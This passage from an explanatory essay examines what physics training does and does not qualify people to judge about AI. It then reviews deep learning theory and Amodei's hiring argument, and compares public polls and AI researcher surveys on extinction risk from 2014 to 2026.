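| Small | 10 layers of 500 neurons | The network learns features, and the theory describes it well |
| Much more than 1 | 500 layers of 10 neurons | The network behaves chaotically, and the theory fails |

The theory also predicts a best ratio, beyond which adding layers makes a network worse. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, should raise this ratio and make deeper networks easier to train.

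*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* deals mostly with the simplest kind of deep network, although Roberts and Yaida expect their method to work for others. It describes the statistics of networks whose parameters start out random, so it can't predict what a particular chatbot will say or do. Roberts and Yaida also kept the experiments that confirmed their formulas in "the privacy of our own computerized notebooks", and told readers that they could easily run their own.

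Later work has qualified the theory. Simon and colleagues explain that even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its final connections start out small enough. This discovery has helped developers choose training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that depth and width affect a language model's performance at different rates, contrary to Kaplan's finding that shape matters little. That supports Roberts and Yaida's view that depth and width are not interchangeable, but not their particular formula. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about such theories, but say that theory "plays little role" in everyday deep learning.

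### Amodei's case for generalists

Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*, discussed why four of Anthropic's first seven founders had backgrounds in physics. Amodei said that in a field such as biology, which has accumulated a lot of knowledge, people need many years to become experts. In a field that is young or moving fast, "really talented generalists can often outperform" people with long experience, whose knowledge may hold them back. He put AI in the second group and said Anthropic had statistics showing that hiring physicists worked, but he didn't share the figures.

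The history of biology partly supports him. Molecular biology was young when Delbrück and Gamow entered it, though both needed help from specialists. Anthropic's experience is also limited to the physicists it chose to hire, who were presumably much better at AI than the average physicist would be.

AI developers still find many of their methods by trial and error, as is typical of a young science, but the field has matured and they now have a great deal of practical knowledge. Kaplan's group went wrong partly over how to warm up a training run and which parameters to count, details that even talented people have to learn. Some of this knowledge soon goes out of date because AI is still moving very fast. Amodei's argument is probably still right about research, though newcomers now have more to learn.

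Amodei's answer is much weaker as an argument about who can judge danger. Midha had asked which skills lead to better designs for AI systems, and Amodei was talking about research and hiring. A researcher with nine bad ideas and one brilliant one is valuable because experiments weed out the bad ones, but someone with the same record would be a terrible adviser on whether a system is safe to release. Many of the dangers also involve older fields. Judging whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing biology, which Amodei himself used as an example of a field that takes years to learn.

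### What physics does not teach

A physics degree doesn't cover the machine learning literature, though a physicist can learn it. Roberts joked to Sequoia Capital that physicists use their hammers on things that "may or may not be nails". He also said biology made no sense to him at all, which suggests ability in physics doesn't carry over to every field.

Physicists also don't study how people and institutions behave, and their usual methods may not work there. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) encourages physicists to work on AI, but its explanation of their success also suggests where that success might end. If any group among 20 parts could interact in its own way, there would be about a million possible interactions to measure, compared with about 20 if the parts form a line and each affects only its neighbours. Physicists can learn the laws of nature from relatively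 few experiments because those laws are closer to the simpler case. Nobody has shown that governments are too, and a treaty can fail because of an election, a trade dispute or one stubborn minister.

Physics training also leaves out philosophy of mind. A physicist can test whether a quantum state survives in the brain, as Tegmark tried to do, but physics doesn't explain why any state should feel like something.

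Physics also doesn't teach people to forecast without a law to extrapolate. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the equations of motion don't change, but nobody has such an equation for investment or new ideas. Roberts told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that speculating about AI was dangerous because "everything you say is wrong", and then guessed that models would stop growing in scale within five years.

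### Matching the skills to the claims

| Kind of claim | Skills from physics that help | What else a speaker needs | Value of training in physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What physics permits | Finding physical limits, rough estimates | Engineering, to know what people can build | High |
| What present systems do | Power laws, simple models, experiments | The machine learning literature and experience with the systems | High for scaling, lower for particular abilities |
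| When something will happen | Rough estimates, extrapolation | Economics and a record of tested forecasts | Moderate at best |
| What a mind is | Testing proposed physical mechanisms | Neuroscience, psychology and philosophy | Low |
| What governments should do | Estimating the power and chips a project needs | Law, economics, politics and a view of what people value | Low |

The ratings are for the training alone, not for what someone like Kaplan has learned since.

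Nobody else has much authority on some of these questions either. AI researchers have disagreed about timing as widely as physicists have. Neuroscientists and philosophers know more about consciousness but have no agreed theory of it. Batterman and Woodward, who draw on philosophy and physics, call "understanding" a very vague word and take no position on whether neural networks have it.

Policy questions are different because specialists can answer parts of them. An expert on arms control may know whether inspectors could detect a secret data centre, and an economist can estimate what a ban would cost. But how much danger people should accept for the sake of new medicines depends on their values, and neither expert has a better claim to decide that than any other citizen.

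A physicist is as entitled as anyone to an opinion on consciousness or treaties, but specialists can know a lot about a question without being able to answer it. Logicians were able to tell Penrose that his proof that the mind is not a machine didn't work, even though they couldn't settle the question themselves.

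## How the public and AI researchers responded

Physicists' training gives them little authority on whether AI endangers humanity, but people may have believed them anyway. Polls since 2015 have measured how many Americans worry that AI will end the human race, and surveys of AI researchers have measured how likely they think this is. Neither set of results has changed in line with the physicists' warnings.

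### Headlines in 2014 and 2023

In December 2014, journalists mostly repeated Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. In 2017, CNBC reported a similar warning from his speech in Lisbon.

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Post* ran the 2014 remark as a news story, although Hawking had been dead for five years. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that the quotation was genuine. The remark probably resurfaced because of recent events in AI. ChatGPT had been out for five months, the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter in March, and Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google to warn about chatbots.

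### Polls on the end of the human race

In a Monmouth University telephone poll of 1,005 American adults in spring 2015, about four months after the BBC interview, 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually "pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth had no earlier figure for this question, so it is unclear whether Hawking had increased the worry. On an older question, 42% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 39% in 1987, long before Hawking spoke about it.

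People who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to be worried (44%) as those who had heard a little (42%) or nothing (47%). This suggests that news coverage didn't persuade many people, but it isn't conclusive, because people who follow the news about AI are more likely to be graduates, and only 28% of graduates were worried.

Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in January 2023. Since April 2023, YouGov has asked a similar question in online surveys about how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The trade site MarketingProfs reported one of the results.

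| Asked in | Source | Adults | Very or somewhat worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University | 1,005 | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | 805 | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 | 43% |
| Spring 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 | 45% |

Worry rose between the two Monmouth polls by more than sampling error can explain. In YouGov's polls it fell by ten points and then recovered to about the same level in spring 2026 as three years earlier. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but it barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

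Question wording makes a large difference to poll results. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still be "concerned" about it because it would be so terrible. When YouGov asked about extinction caused by "a technology", without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned. That was slightly fewer than for AI in spring 2026, even though the broader category includes AI.

Answers to questions about likelihood vary even more. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from around the start of June 2026 in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

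The figures from September 2026 are higher. Mid-month, after several AI researchers had issued warnings, a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But such concern was already widespread in May 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives had also hardly changed since March.

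### Whom people trust

None of these polls isolates the effect of physicists' warnings. To measure it, pollsters would have to show a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who weren't shown it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. But people who distrust a company may still believe its leaders when they say its product is dangerous. In the POLITICO poll, about half thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere. None of the three polls covered physicists, so they don't show whether Hawking or Tegmark would have been more convincing than the industry's leaders.

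### What AI researchers think

Three large surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences about the worst outcomes.

| Survey | Replies | Share of those invited | Median probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The 2016 question was about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that can do everything people can. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the median answer. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that the 2022 survey repeated the question and had the same median. The 2023 figure is the median answer to a more direct question, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

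The typical AI researcher saw a one in 20 chance of disaster in 2016 and the same chance in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT and Hinton's warning. By this measure, researchers didn't move closer to Hawking's view, but they hadn't dismissed it to begin with. Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, conducted before Hawking's 2014 article, had also found considerable concern.

Researchers' answers varied widely around the median. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean for the direct question in 2023 to 16.2%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The answers also depended on the wording. Other respondents were asked how likely extinction or disempowerment was as a result of people being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. That figure and the first group's 5% can't both be right, because every disaster of this kind is also a disaster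 caused by AI. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and gave a round number that felt small enough.

The low response rates are a further problem. If the 85% who didn't reply in 2023 were like those who did, the median for the whole field is 5%, but if most of them thought the risk was practically zero, the true median is practically zero too. People who turn up to discuss the subject can be very different from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly different version of the direct question.

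*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

Researchers still use the 2023 figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models, whose median was 10%. The models learned from what people have written, so their agreement with each other is not independent evidence.

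### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Most researchers' estimates stayed low, but two of the most famous researchers, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public in 2023. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Bengio signed the pause letter in March. Hinton left Google at the start of May, explaining that models such as GPT-4 were on course to be much smarter than he had expected. Later that month, both were among more than 350 experts and public figures who signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

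LeCun did not join them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%. LeCun's figure is at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's, although both helped invent the same technology. A layperson who wants to defer to the experts therefore has to choose among them, much as readers did in 2015 when Naam and Alexander published their rival lists of researchers.

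Younger researchers started the next round of public discussion. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10% within ten years.

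### Which explanation fits the dates

Physicists, progress in AI and warnings from insiders could each have changed people's minds. In order, the main events and measurements are:

- 2014: Hawking's article and BBC interview.
- Spring 2015: 44% of Americans are worried.
- 2016: AI researchers' median is 5%.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: 55% of Americans are worried.
- March to May 2023: the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement.
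- Autumn 2023: YouGov's figure is 43%, compared with 46% in April, and the researchers' median is still 5%.
- September 2026: Coxon's resignation, followed by polls showing 63% and 73%.

The timing of the physicists' warnings is a poor match for the rise in public concern. Hawking gave his most famous warning before the 2015 poll, in which most people were not worried, and he died five years before the 2023 poll, in which most were. He and Tegmark may still have prepared people to take ChatGPT seriously, but such a delayed effect is almost impossible to detect in polls taken eight years apart.

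Progress in AI is a better fit for the rise to 55%. By January 2023, before the pause letter and Hinton's warning, 60% of Americans had heard of products such as ChatGPT. But those who had heard a lot about AI were again no more worried than the rest, and much else had happened since 2015. Progress also can't explain why concern fell in 2024, when the models were improving quickly. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same Americans in early spring and summer. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to about 40%, which is within the margin of error, although AI had kept advancing. People may notice progress mainly when it gives them something new to use, as ChatGPT did.

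The insiders' warnings of 2023 didn't produce a lasting rise either, since YouGov's figure was slightly lower that November than before Hinton spoke. An effect from such warnings in September 2026 is more plausible. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) summarises a poll from the second week after Coxon's post, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connected the POLITICO result with "warnings from industry figures". Without polls that asked the same extinction question just before and just after the warnings, nobody can say how large any effect was or whether it will last.

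None of the three explanations alone accounts for the growing gap between liberals and conservatives. Both groups saw the same machines and could hear the same warnings, so political loyalties probably affected whom they believed. President Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax, according to SmarterArticles.

Progress in AI is the best explanation for why some leading researchers changed their minds, because Hinton gave it as his reason. Their authority then helped make extinction a respectable subject for newspapers and politicians. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea within days. Amodei trained as a physicist, but people listened to him because he runs Anthropic.

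### Science fiction or respectable science?

Some critics think famous outsiders did harm. A dramatic sentence from Hawking invited pictures of the Terminator, and many AI researchers responded to those pictures rather than to his argument. Laypeople could easily conclude that the subject was fantasy. In September 2026, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute still described Terminator scenarios as a large distraction from real issues.

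However, AI researchers were among the thousands who signed Tegmark's first open letter, weeks after the BBC interview. In the 2016 survey, 48% of the researchers who replied wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Talk of killer robots may have made the subject disreputable, but it had not turned many of them against research on the risks.

The case that physicists helped is somewhat stronger than the case that they did harm, because the letter and the research grants that followed it were concrete results. Both came from Tegmark's organising, with help from AI researchers, and not from Hawking's fame alone. Any harm is harder to measure, since researchers who avoided the subject because it sounded like a film would have left no comparable record.
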